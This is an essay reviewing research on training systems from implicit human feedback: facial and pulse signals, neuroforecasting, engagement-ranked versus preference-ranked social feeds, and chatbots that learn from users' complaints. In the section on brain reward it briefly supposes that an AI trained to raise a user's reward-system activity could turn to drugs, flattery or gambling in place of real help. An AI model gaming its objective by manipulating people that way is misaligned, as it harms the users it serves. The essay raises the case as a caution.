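In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used people's reactions as feedback instead of asking for judgments. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's score, so the researchers knew what the viewers wanted to happen. The viewers knew only that the researchers were recording their reactions for research. A neural network learned to predict the points from their facial movements and head position.

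Ten new people then watched a taxi that learned from their faces as it drove. It did better than a random driver in nine of the ten sessions, which is encouraging, though a random driver is a low bar. In seven sessions it ended up favouring a ranking of the three events that leads to the best driving. The network could also rank performances on a different task, in which a robot sorted rubbish. When the researchers combined all the viewers' reactions, the network's ranking of eight performances had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking.

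The faces contained useful information, but it was hard to read. The researchers had also tried to rank the events in the game by reading the faces, with the events disguised. Five of the six did better than chance, but only one by a statistically convincing margin.

McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, used the pulse. Four people each spent about 20 minutes driving around a simulated maze with a sensor on one finger. Fear and stress divert blood away from the fingers and make the pulse wave smaller. A neural network learned to predict the size of the wave from the driver's view, so it could later react to new scenes without a driver. The total reward was

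$$\hat{r} = \lambda r + (1 - \lambda)\tilde{r}$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, such as driving fast, and $\tilde{r}$ is the predicted size of the pulse wave, which is larger when the driver is calm. With $\lambda$ at 0.25, the car learned faster than with the task reward alone. When $\lambda$ was too low, it stayed safe by barely moving. The predicted pulse also worked better than a simple reward for keeping away from walls, so the network had apparently learned something more about danger. These results used a network trained on one driver, though McDuff and Kapoor report similar data from the others.

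The method suits a maze in which the stressful moments are also dangerous. Elsewhere, a person's pulse wave could shrink because they are enjoying a roller coaster. An assistant that tried to keep its user calm would discourage stressful things the user may want to do, such as job interviews and first dates.

### Forecasting what a crowd will choose

The best evidence that bodily signals contain something people's answers leave out comes from neuroforecasting, which uses brain activity in a small group to predict what a much larger group will do. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, used brain scans from two earlier experiments. In one, 37 people decided whether to fund crowdfunding projects, and in the other, 40 people decided whether to watch videos. The researchers then had 2,956 internet users make choices about the projects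 and 992 make choices about the videos. They tested how much of the variation in the items' popularity they could explain with data from the scanned groups:

| Items | Scanned group's choices | Scanned group's brain activity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdfunding projects | 10% | 25% | 31% |
| Videos | 0.5% | 22% | 23% |

The useful activity was in the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that responds to the prospect of reward. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, predicted each scanned person's own choices but not the crowd's. Genevsky and colleagues explain this by splitting the value of an option into two parts:

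$$U = V_{\text{shared}} + V_{\text{individual}}$$

They argue that the nucleus accumbens reflects an early emotional reaction that people largely share, while a person's final choice also reflects their own memories and circumstances, which makes it a noisier predictor of what other people will do. In support of this, people's brain responses to the same items were more alike in the nucleus accumbens than in the medial prefrontal cortex.

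If this explanation is right, the method predicts crowds well because it leaves out much of what is distinctive about each person. That omission is a serious drawback for an assistant that serves one user. An earlier study, *Audience preferences are predicted by temporal reliability of neural processing*, also used what people's brain responses had in common and ignored the differences.

Several other studies support this. *When Brain Beats Behavior*, the original crowdfunding study, cites evidence that activity in the nucleus accumbens can forecast song downloads two years later, as well as responses to advertisements and appeals for small loans. *Health news sharing is reflected in distributed reward-related brain activity* (Doré, Scholz and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies in which a brain pattern associated with reward helped predict how widely people shared news articles, beyond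 what self-reports predicted. *Harnessing Neuroimaging to Reduce Socioeconomic Disparities in Chronic Disease* describes work by Emily Falk and colleagues in which brain activity predicted the success of health campaigns better than self-reports did. In Falk's best-known study, about thirty smokers watched advertisements from three campaigns. Their brain activity correctly predicted how the campaigns would rank and their own ratings did not, but a random ranking of three campaigns would be correct one time in six.

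Genevsky and colleagues also worked with small numbers, since the published standard errors imply only about 36 projects and 32 videos to forecast. They reused old scans, so they tested the forecasts on new crowds but did not show that scanning new people would give the same result. Their estimate that 20–25 scanned people are enough comes from resampling the same scans. For the videos, the paper's text reports $t = 4.09$ for the nucleus accumbens, but the figures in its table imply about 2.8. Both results are significant.

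Ordinary choices forecast crowdfunding better when the internet users resembled the scanned group. Among the most similar quarter of users, the scanned group's choices explained 19% of the variation in crowdfunding, compared with 21% for brain activity. For forecasting crowdfunding, it might be cheaper to recruit a more representative group than to scan anyone. However, choices did not forecast the videos, even among the most similar users.

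Different studies also use activity in different parts of the brain. Falk's smoking study used the medial prefrontal cortex, but activity there did not forecast the crowd's behavior in the study by Genevsky and colleagues. *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources* found that people clicked less on anti-smoking banners that evoked brain patterns associated with negative emotion and vividness. When researchers can choose among many regions and patterns, some will match the outcome by chance, so the most convincing tests specify the region in advance.

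Even a reliable forecast would predict people's behaviour, not their values. *Intersubject correlations in reward and mentalizing brain circuits separately predict persuasiveness* used activity in brain circuits for reward and for thinking about other minds to predict the persuasiveness of Islamic State videos. A company could use the same method to find out which messages persuade people, but an AI system should not conclude that people value whatever persuades them.

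### One reaction, several possible causes

In 2006 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack criticised what he called reverse inference, which means concluding from activity in a brain region that someone is in a particular mental state. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{state} \mid \text{activity}) = \frac{P(\text{activity} \mid \text{state})\,P(\text{state})}{P(\text{activity})}$$

If many mental states activate a brain region, activity there is weak evidence for any one of them. Using a database of published studies, Poldrack calculated that activity in Broca's area, a region known for its role in language, should raise our confidence that a task involves language from 50% to only 69%. Similarly, the nucleus accumbens is known for its role in reward, but activity there does not establish that someone wants what they see.

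Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues made a similar argument about faces in a 2019 review. People often feel angry without scowling, and they scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. How people express an emotion also varies with culture and situation. Cui and colleagues accept that a smile could mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration.

A defender can reply that modern decoders do not assume a fixed meaning for each brain region or facial expression. Cui's network predicted points without naming any emotion, and researchers tested it on recordings they had not used for training. This reply works as long as conditions stay the same. In the taxi game, a frown probably meant that the taxi had crashed, because little else was happening. At home, someone may frown at the robot, a phone bill or the sun in their eyes, so the accuracy measured in the laboratory no longer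 applies.

Error-related potentials are a more specific problem because they occur when events differ from what a person expected, whether or not the person disapproves. Achanccaray and colleagues describe them as responses to unexpected robot behaviour. A traveller whose assistant finds an unexpectedly cheap direct flight will be surprised and delighted. Someone who has often seen a manager take credit for other people's work may strongly disapprove without being surprised.

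The signal seems to depend on whether a movement serves the person's goal, not just on how rare the movement is. In the experiments by Iturrate and colleagues, the devices moved randomly at first and made many mistakes, then improved, but decoding accuracy stayed about the same throughout. However, the researchers had assigned the goal, and a wrong movement was just one that went away from a target. None of the robot experiments tested whether a decoder could distinguish a clumsy action from an unfair one. Researchers could test this with actions that are unexpected but welcome, and with actions that are expected but wrong.

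### Brain reward as a foundation for AI values

In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2017), Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay suggest working out what AI systems should value by starting from the emotional systems in the brain that humans share with other mammals, such as those for fear, care and play. They treat human values as the product of these systems, human thought, and a long history of social and cultural change. This could give an AI system some prior knowledge of what matters to people, which would help it choose among the many explanations that fit their behaviour. But most disagreements about what an AI system should do come from human thought and from social and cultural history. For example, two people with the same capacity for care can disagree about whether to eat meat.

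Patrick Butlin considers a more direct proposal in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021). If the human brain learns by reinforcement, each of us has something like a reward function, and an AI system could try to promote what that function rewards. Butlin sees some reason to think this would help people lead good lives, but says that whether it would is very uncertain, because psychologists have not settled how human reward works or how it relates to what people want.

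Bernheim and Rangel argue that addictive drugs can disrupt the system that predicts reward, so a strong response to a cue may be a symptom of addiction. A capable AI system trained to increase activity in someone's reward system might find that drugs, flattery or gambling work better than helping them. Someone would have to decide which kinds of reward count, because the recordings would not show this.

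### Consent and the law

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), an earlier conference version of Kim's work, recommends error-related potentials because they are "automatically and involuntarily generated". This is a disadvantage for consent, because a person can skip a survey question or lie in answer to it, but someone wearing an EEG cap cannot choose to let the system record their reaction to the robot but not their reaction to a colleague. People know when they are wearing a cap, but they may not notice a camera recording their face from across a room. McDuff and Kapoor note that a pulse can also be measured without touching the person.

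Cui and colleagues warn that companies could secretly record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages, infer their beliefs and make the messages more persuasive. They also point out that people who know about the system may fake their reactions to manipulate it. Zhang and colleagues call for encryption, informed consent and safeguards against decoding private thoughts and feelings.

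The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It treats most other emotion recognition as high-risk and requires organisations that use such systems to inform the people exposed to them. The Act's definition covers emotions and intentions inferred from biometric data, which includes physical, physiological and behavioural characteristics. Its preamble lists satisfaction as an emotion, so an office assistant that learned from its users' satisfied faces would probably be illegal in the EU, though the same assistant could be legal at home. It is less clear whether a brain response to a robot's mistake counts as an emotion.

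The United States has no general federal law on neural data, but some states regulate it. In 2024, Colorado added neural data to the sensitive data that companies need consent to process. But its definition covers only biological data that companies use or intend to use to identify people, so it may not apply to a company that uses brain recordings only as feedback. California's 2024 law has no such condition. It covers measurements of activity in the central or peripheral nervous system and lets consumers limit how companies use them. It excludes information inferred from non-neural data, so any limits on inferring the same reaction from someone's face would have to come from other privacy rules.

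In November 2025, UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology that calls for stronger protection of mental privacy but does not bind governments. People also cannot easily give meaningful consent when they do not know what a recording will reveal. Someone who agrees to let an assistant detect dissatisfaction today may be handing over data from which a better decoder could later infer much more.

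## Field studies of feeds ranked by clicks and by stated preferences

Billions of people use recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or products they see. These systems are the longest-running large-scale use of implicit signals. Researchers have tested whether the resulting feeds match what users say they want, and platforms have run their own tests.

### How a feed turns reactions into a ranking

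X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its main feed. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, describe how it works. When someone opens the feed, the software gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from other accounts. A model then estimates how likely the person is to react to each post in each of 15 ways, such as liking it or replying. The software combines these probabilities into a score, removes unsuitable posts and inserts advertisements among the rest. The basic score is

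$$S = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight the company gives that reaction. Viewing time can enter the sum as a probability too. In 2023, one of Twitter's predictions was whether the user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

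The weights can decide which post comes first. According to Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Twitter's published weights in 2023 included 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the value of a reply to 5. If the other two weights stayed the same, the change could reverse the order of two posts like these:

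| Post | Like | Retweet | Reply | Score in 2023 | Score with the new reply weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 20% | 3% | 1% | 0.265 | 0.18 |
| Provocative opinion | 4% | 1% | 2% | 0.30 | 0.13 |

The score does not depend on why people react. Li and Gao treat replies as more thoughtful than likes because replies take more effort. Their data give this some support. In a collection of tweets about the 2024 US election, replies made up 46% of the reactions to tweets that linked to credible sources, and 33% for tweets that linked to less credible sources. But an angry reply also takes effort, and it raises the score as much as a friendly one.

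### Rushed choices and Facebook friends

People often react to a post before they have thought about it. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, argue that a recommender trained on quick reactions will learn prejudices that its users would reject on reflection. In their model, the probability that someone clicks on a post is

$$P(\text{click}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u(1 - b_f\,g)}}$$

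Here $u$ is how much the person values the post, and $g$ is 1 if the post comes from someone outside their own group and 0 otherwise. The bias $b_f$ is larger when people choose quickly. Suppose a user values two posts equally, at $u = 1$, and only one comes from their own group. They click on that one 73% of the time. They click on the other 71% of the time if they choose slowly and their bias is 0.1, and 62% of the time if they rush and their bias is 0.5. A recommender trained on the rushed clicks will estimate a preference for posts from the user's own group.

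Ranking can magnify a small bias. If many posts have similar click rates, a slight penalty is enough to push a post below all of them. A recommender also ranks a new post by how people reacted to similar ones, so a bias against some of a group's posts can lower the rank of the group's other posts.

The formula is flawed because it multiplies the value $u$ by the bias. When people click on something less than half the time, $u$ is negative, so the formula predicts more clicks on posts from outside the group. Subtracting a fixed penalty from $u$ instead would fix this without changing the argument.

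Agan and colleagues tested the idea on 981 Americans, who each chose four films from a set of 42 and would get a link to watch one of their choices. A stranger recommended each film, and the researchers randomly gave the strangers names that suggested a race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and a clock that counted in minutes, while others had five minutes and a clock that counted in milliseconds. The unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group. Among the rushed participants, the gap was 3.1 points, from a base rate of 17.8% for films recommended by outsiders.

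The researchers then trained one recommender on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same new people. The first ranked films from a person's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, and the second ranked them about one place higher.

The design is good because the names were random and the result does not depend on survey answers, but judging by the reported significance levels, the difference between 1.4 and 3.1 points could be chance. A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no significant favouritism in either condition, and the estimate was slightly smaller for rushed choices (0.5 points) than for unhurried ones (0.8). Recommenders trained on these choices still ranked the men's own group higher, by 3.3 places after rushed choices and 1.9 after unhurried ones. Agan and colleagues explain that a recommender averages over many choices,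 so it can expose a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves. But it could also have learned a chance pattern in one sample.

Two new *Automating Automaticity* experiments could settle this, but Agan's 2025 registration of them includes no results. Each study has 1,600 white men, with a rushed group that gets five minutes in one study and one minute in the other. According to the registration, the smallest difference the studies can reliably detect is 2.1 points. The difference in the first experiment was 1.7 points, so the five-minute study could miss an effect of the original size.

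The 2023 paper also examined Facebook. On video calls, 662 American users shared their screens while an interviewer recorded the first 60 posts in their News Feed. The users rated how much they wanted to see each post that came from a person, on a scale from 1 to 7. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed ranked those from people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. For 436 of the users, the researchers also recorded the first 60 friend suggestions in People You May Know. They detected no favouritism there and could rule out an advantage of more than 0.19 places.

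In a separate survey, people said they thought more carefully about whom to add as a friend than about which posts to interact with, which fits the theory. The researchers also studied 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. The own-group advantage was 1.11 places in News Feed and about a fifth of a place in friend suggestions, but the sample was too small to show clearly that the two systems differed.

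The researchers also checked which posts 104 of the American users had most recently liked or commented on, and 60% came from the user's own group. Own-group posts made up 45% of the ten posts these users said they most wanted to see and 51% of the first ten posts in their feeds.

Close friendship, as well as prejudice, could explain the favouritism. People may have closer friendships within their own race, and Facebook could rank close friends higher for good reasons. Agan and colleagues found the same favouritism when they looked only at posts from outside the user's family, but this does not rule out an effect of close friendship.

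A more basic objection is that white users may have exaggerated how much they wanted to see posts from Black friends in order to look good. News Feed would then look biased even if it ranked posts exactly as users actually wanted. Agan and colleagues reply that they did not tell users the study was about race, and that none of the 50 users they asked had guessed, which is reasonably convincing. They also argue that the same exaggeration should have made the friend suggestions look biased. This argument is weaker because users were asked how familiar each suggested person was, and someone who wants to seem unprejudiced has little reason to lie about whether they know a person.

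### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had chosen, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about them, including whether they wanted to see tweets like that on Twitter. The chronological tweets reflect whom a user follows, so comparing the two sets shows what the algorithm adds to that choice.

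These are the main differences between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| How readers felt about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

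The tweets the algorithm selected also made readers slightly happier. Overall, users only slightly preferred them to the tweets in the chronological feed, and they liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological feed's.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences, using the ten tweets each user most wanted to see of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and its tweets made users happier. It was less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. It also contained less hostility towards the user's own side than Twitter's feed, but about as much towards the other side. Giving people what they say they want could therefore make their feeds more agreeable but more one-sided.

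This contrasts with the Facebook study, in which users' ratings showed no racial favouritism. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately, in which case asking them to reflect would not remove the bias. When the researchers changed the simulated feed to break ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, it contained much less hostility towards the other side and did not become more one-sided.

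The simulation drew on only about twenty tweets per user, and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of them. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. The same users reported what they wanted to see and how each tweet made them feel, so the finding that the tweets they wanted made them happier is unsurprising.

Users might have rejected angry political tweets just to look good. The researchers also had GPT-4 judge the tweets' anger and hostility, and its judgments broadly agreed with the users'. This agreement supports the findings about what the tweets contained, but it doesn't show what the users really wanted. However, the users turned down tweets from the other side while accepting tweets that attacked it. This is some evidence that they weren't just trying to look good, since someone trying to appear fair-minded would be unlikely to answer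 that way.

### Articles people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. People rated how much they "actually" wanted to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to. The researchers then built recommenders by training one set of models to predict the first rating and another to predict the second.

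In the main experiment, 6,488 new people looked at 42 of the posts and marked which articles they wanted to read now or save for later. The models used these reactions to predict what each person would think of the ten remaining articles. Each participant then received a recommendation, which was either the article that one set of models predicted they would most want to read or a random article. Participants could choose the recommended article or a random one from the ten, but everyone ended up reading and rating the recommended article.

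The main comparison covered 2,504 people for whom the two sets of models recommended different articles. For example, the ideal-preference models were more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference models were more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal.

| Measure | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
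| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received an ideal-preference recommendation also said they would pay 19% more per month for the service. Both kinds of personalized recommendation did better than a random article on every measure.

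Both sets of models in this experiment learned from the same reactions to predict ratings that people had given, but the ratings answered different questions. The experiment was therefore not a contest between behaviour and stated preferences, although people often describe it as one. An implicit signal can help to predict either what someone is tempted to read or what they wish they would read, depending on the answers a developer trains the model to match.

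Participants' wish to look good is a serious problem for this study. Almost everyone knows that financial advice is supposed to be more worthwhile than celebrity gossip, so people may have said the advice made them better off because that seemed the right answer. Each person rated only one article, which made it less obvious that the researchers were comparing the two kinds. People also admitted to enjoying the gossip more, so they were not hiding all their less respectable tastes.

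The experiment would have been more convincing if the researchers had measured what people did later. The only behaviour they recorded was whether people chose to read an article, and that favoured actual preferences. The prices people said they would pay were hypothetical, and people tend to overstate those. Their answers about using the service again were only predictions, and the difference was small. A stronger test would let people use both services for a month and record which one they kept.

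### New feeds on real platforms

Two experiments reported in 2026 studied feeds on live platforms. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes one, in which William Brady and colleagues built three feeds for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders write their own ranking algorithms. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,000 American users to one feed for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another showed the newest posts first. The third reduced the influence of people who post very often, ranked toxic posts lower and favoured constructive ones.

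The engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Its users also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly. After the election, users of the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did.

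Random assignment makes the enjoyment result more credible, since users' desire to look good would probably affect answers in all three groups about equally. But the third feed followed the researchers' idea of a better conversation rather than each user's stated preferences. The experiment shows that a platform can reduce outrage without making its users less happy, at least over two months among Bluesky's mostly left-leaning users.

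Ziv Epstein and colleagues asked 715 X users to fill in a questionnaire on 19 values, from humility to hedonism, then scored the posts in each user's feeds on the same values. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that X's algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people reacting more to content they disagree with.

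People's wish to look good is more likely to distort this result. If most people exaggerate their humility in the questionnaire, a feed full of boasting will seem to conflict with their values even if they like it. The researchers could check for this by comparing each user's feed with another user's answers. If the feed conflicted with those answers as much as with the user's own, the mismatch would reflect ideals that most people profess rather than anything personal.

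*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) used the same theory of values to let people design their own feeds. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, users chose how much weight to give each value, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-based ones. Epstein warns that feeds ranked by stated values could just echo people's tastes, like the simulated Twitter feed.

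In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 young Americans to design a news feed for an imaginary person, to try to stop the wish to look good from affecting their choices. The participants favoured accurate and varied news, and thought their feeds were better and more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement. But the researchers had deliberately recruited people whose stated and revealed preferences differed. People may also choose more respectable news for someone else than they would want for themselves, so this method could make the distortion worse.

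### Paying people to leave Facebook

If people spend time on a platform because they value it, they should be worse off without it. Researchers tested this by paying Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues report in *Human bias in algorithm design* that the users' well-being improved and that their Facebook use was 22% lower after the experiment ended.

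The improvement in well-being was also self-reported, and the participants knew they had left Facebook. Someone paid to give up a bad habit may expect to feel better and say so. The drop in later use is harder to explain this way, because nobody was still paying them to stay away. Morewedge and colleagues take the drop as a sign that part of the earlier use was habit. People may instead have lost touch with conversations on Facebook or found other ways to pass the time. On either explanation, their earlier viewing time overstated how much they would want to use Facebook after a break. But they also returned to most of their earlier use, which suggests that Facebook gave them something they wanted, or that the habit survived a month away.

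### What platforms learned from surveys

Platforms can run larger and longer experiments than academics, but rarely publish them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence from leaked documents, published studies and a workshop that included staff from seven platforms.

Ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform longer. When researchers gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent over the next three months fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets per day. The normal feeds also filter out poor content, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. On Facebook, the chronological feed increased the share of untrustworthy content people saw by 70%.

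The Twitter figure seems odd given that users in the survey by Milli and colleagues barely preferred the algorithm's tweets. People may return because the tweets are slightly better, or because the algorithm holds their attention in ways they do not value. We cannot tell which from these two studies.

Short-term engagement can also mislead a platform about its own interests. YouTube once lowered the ranking of sensational, tabloid-style videos. People watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but after three months viewing had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook stopped using several measures of quality to rank some users' feeds, including one that detected clickbait. After a month those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Both findings come from users' behavior, so they aren't open to the objection that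 people gave answers to look good.

To learn more directly what people want, platforms ask a small random sample of users about particular posts, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" Random sampling avoids a problem with clicks, most of which can come from a few very active users. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys. They cannot ask everyone about every post, so they train models to predict the answers from other data, including past engagement. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual answers. Such predictions explain only about 4% of the variation in answers, so a feed ranked by them may poorly reflect what a particular user would say.

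Survey models have still had some encouraging results. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts using predicted answers to the "worth your time" question, which reduced views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms also said at least one of their survey models predicted whether people would keep using the service, although Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

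Survey answers depend heavily on the question. People respond differently to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" They also tend to give four or five out of five, so YouTube has used a scale running from "not good" through "good" and "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding". Even honest answers can serve the company more than the user. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change.

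Platforms also let users say what they want through controls such as "see less like this". Apart from choosing whom to follow, only a few percent of users on most platforms use these controls. Their responses can still be informative. When Facebook used clicks on the small X in the corner of a post to predict what people would dislike, survey ratings of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%.

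### Users who train the algorithm

Most recommenders treat a click or a like as a reaction to the item on the screen, but a user who knows that the system is learning may also click to influence what it recommends next. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* with 750 people and a music player they had built. They told some participants that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and others that it relied mainly on how long people listened. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second.

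The researchers also told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end and the other half that the data would be used only to study people's musical tastes. Those who expected recommendations used the buttons more. Cen notes in her summary, *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms*, that people also changed behaviours the instructions had not mentioned, which makes it less likely that they were just doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

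Nearly half the participants said they did this on real platforms too. Some ignored things they liked so that the algorithm would not show them too much similar content. Others browsed in a private window or kept separate accounts for different moods.

Steering weakens one supposed advantage of implicit signals, that people do not shape them to make an impression. A listener who skips a song they enjoy, to keep similar songs out of their recommendations, is trying to influence what the system infers about them, much as a survey respondent might shape their answers. But the skip may also be better evidence of what the listener wants from the service than an honest reaction to the song would be. The system cannot easily distinguish this skip from one by someone who dislikes the song. Users may also be wrong about how the algorithm works, and if a platform changes its algorithm, the old data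 may no longer predict what people will do.

### Why platforms cannot just ask

Morewedge and colleagues think designers rely too much on behaviour. They cite Netflix users who fill their watch lists with highbrow films but then stream lowbrow ones. In the two-selves model, an algorithm that learns only from what people stream will serve the impulsive self.

Morewedge and colleagues nevertheless reject replacing behaviour with stated preferences, because people often cannot explain why they prefer something, as in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study. This is a good reason not to build a feed from users' theories about their own tastes, but a weaker objection to the surveys described above, which mostly asked people whether they wanted to see something, not why. Morewedge and colleagues themselves say that people can tell whether they want something.

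The practical problems with asking people what they want seem more serious. A platform gets very few answers, has to predict the rest largely from behaviour, and can change the result by rewording the question. Even accurate answers may lead to a feed that favours posts matching people's politics. Behaviour can also reveal preferences that people do not know they have. A listener who has never heard Malian blues cannot ask for it, but a music service can play one song and check whether they listen to the end.

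## Chatbots trained on how their users react

Chatbots collect many of the same signals as feeds, and one that feeds seldom get, because users reply to them in words. Suppose the traveller asks a chatbot to plan three days in Washington, D.C. They might press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, although few users do. They might ask again in different words, object that a museum on the list closes on Mondays, or copy the plan into an email and edit it there. Or they might leave, and come back the next day or never. (Researchers have also recorded people's gaze and mouse movements as they read chatbot answers.)

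Most of these reactions have more than one explanation. A user who leaves right after an answer may be satisfied or may have given up. A user may copy text to use it or to show a colleague that it is wrong. Follow-up messages are usually clearer. Researchers usually call all such messages implicit feedback, but "that's wrong" is a stated judgment and a rephrased request is an implicit signal.

When a user edits a chatbot's draft, the developer can see both the draft and the version the user preferred. In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues assume that the edited text is better than the draft, though not necessarily perfect. A developer can then treat the edited text as the winner of a comparison and the draft as the loser. The paper's method worked even with weak and noisy edits. An edit could still mislead the system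 if the user added something the chatbot could not have known, such as the name of a friend they are meeting.

### Finding approval and complaints in conversations

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for feedback in 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models. They set aside conversations that were offensive or not in English, which left 223. Of these, 77 contained feedback on an earlier answer, which they sorted into five types:

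| Type | What the traveller might write | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "I meant three full days, not counting flights" | 37 |
| Asks for something missing | "Are you sure? Is it open on Monday?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, that museum is in New York" | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Approves | "Great, thank you!" | 9 |

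They then had a language model search for the same types of feedback. In the conversations they had already read, it found 58 of the 101 real cases and wrongly flagged 76 other passages. Across the whole collection, it found about 174,000 pieces of feedback, with roughly 15 complaints for every approval. This imbalance makes sense because users may get a better answer by complaining, but not by saying thanks.

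The simplest way to use these labels is to train a model to imitate the answers that users praised. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this with about 8,400 answers and three small models. A human judge preferred the trained models to the originals 69–82% of the time. But the original models had never learned to hold a conversation, so almost any chats would have helped. GPT-4 preferred the largest model to its original version 78% of the time after training on praised answers, and 75% of the time after training on randomly chosen chats. With two other automatic judges, the advantage of praised answers was four and six points.

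To learn from complaints as well, they used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer, rather than pairs of answers to compare. It makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. Adding complaints improved the results by another one to four points.

### Learning from a complaint in hindsight

A label of "bad" doesn't record what was wrong with the answer, which is the most useful part of many complaints. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use the user's whole message. A chatbot can often improve its answer after seeing the user's objection, and their method relies on this.

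In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The chatbot answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. The training program adds the complaint to the original request, as a hint, and calculates how likely the same model would now be to write each word of its original answer. The training signal for word $y_i$ is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

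Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to the word, $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the user's follow-up, and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before that word. Suppose the model gives "water" a probability of 0.6 without the complaint and 0.06 with it. The signal is then $\log 0.1$, or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.70 to 0.77, its signal is about +0.1, and training makes it slightly more likely. The model gradually learns to give the answer it would have given if its input had included the user's follow-up. A follow-up unrelated to the answer hardly changes the probabilities, so training on it hardly changes the model.

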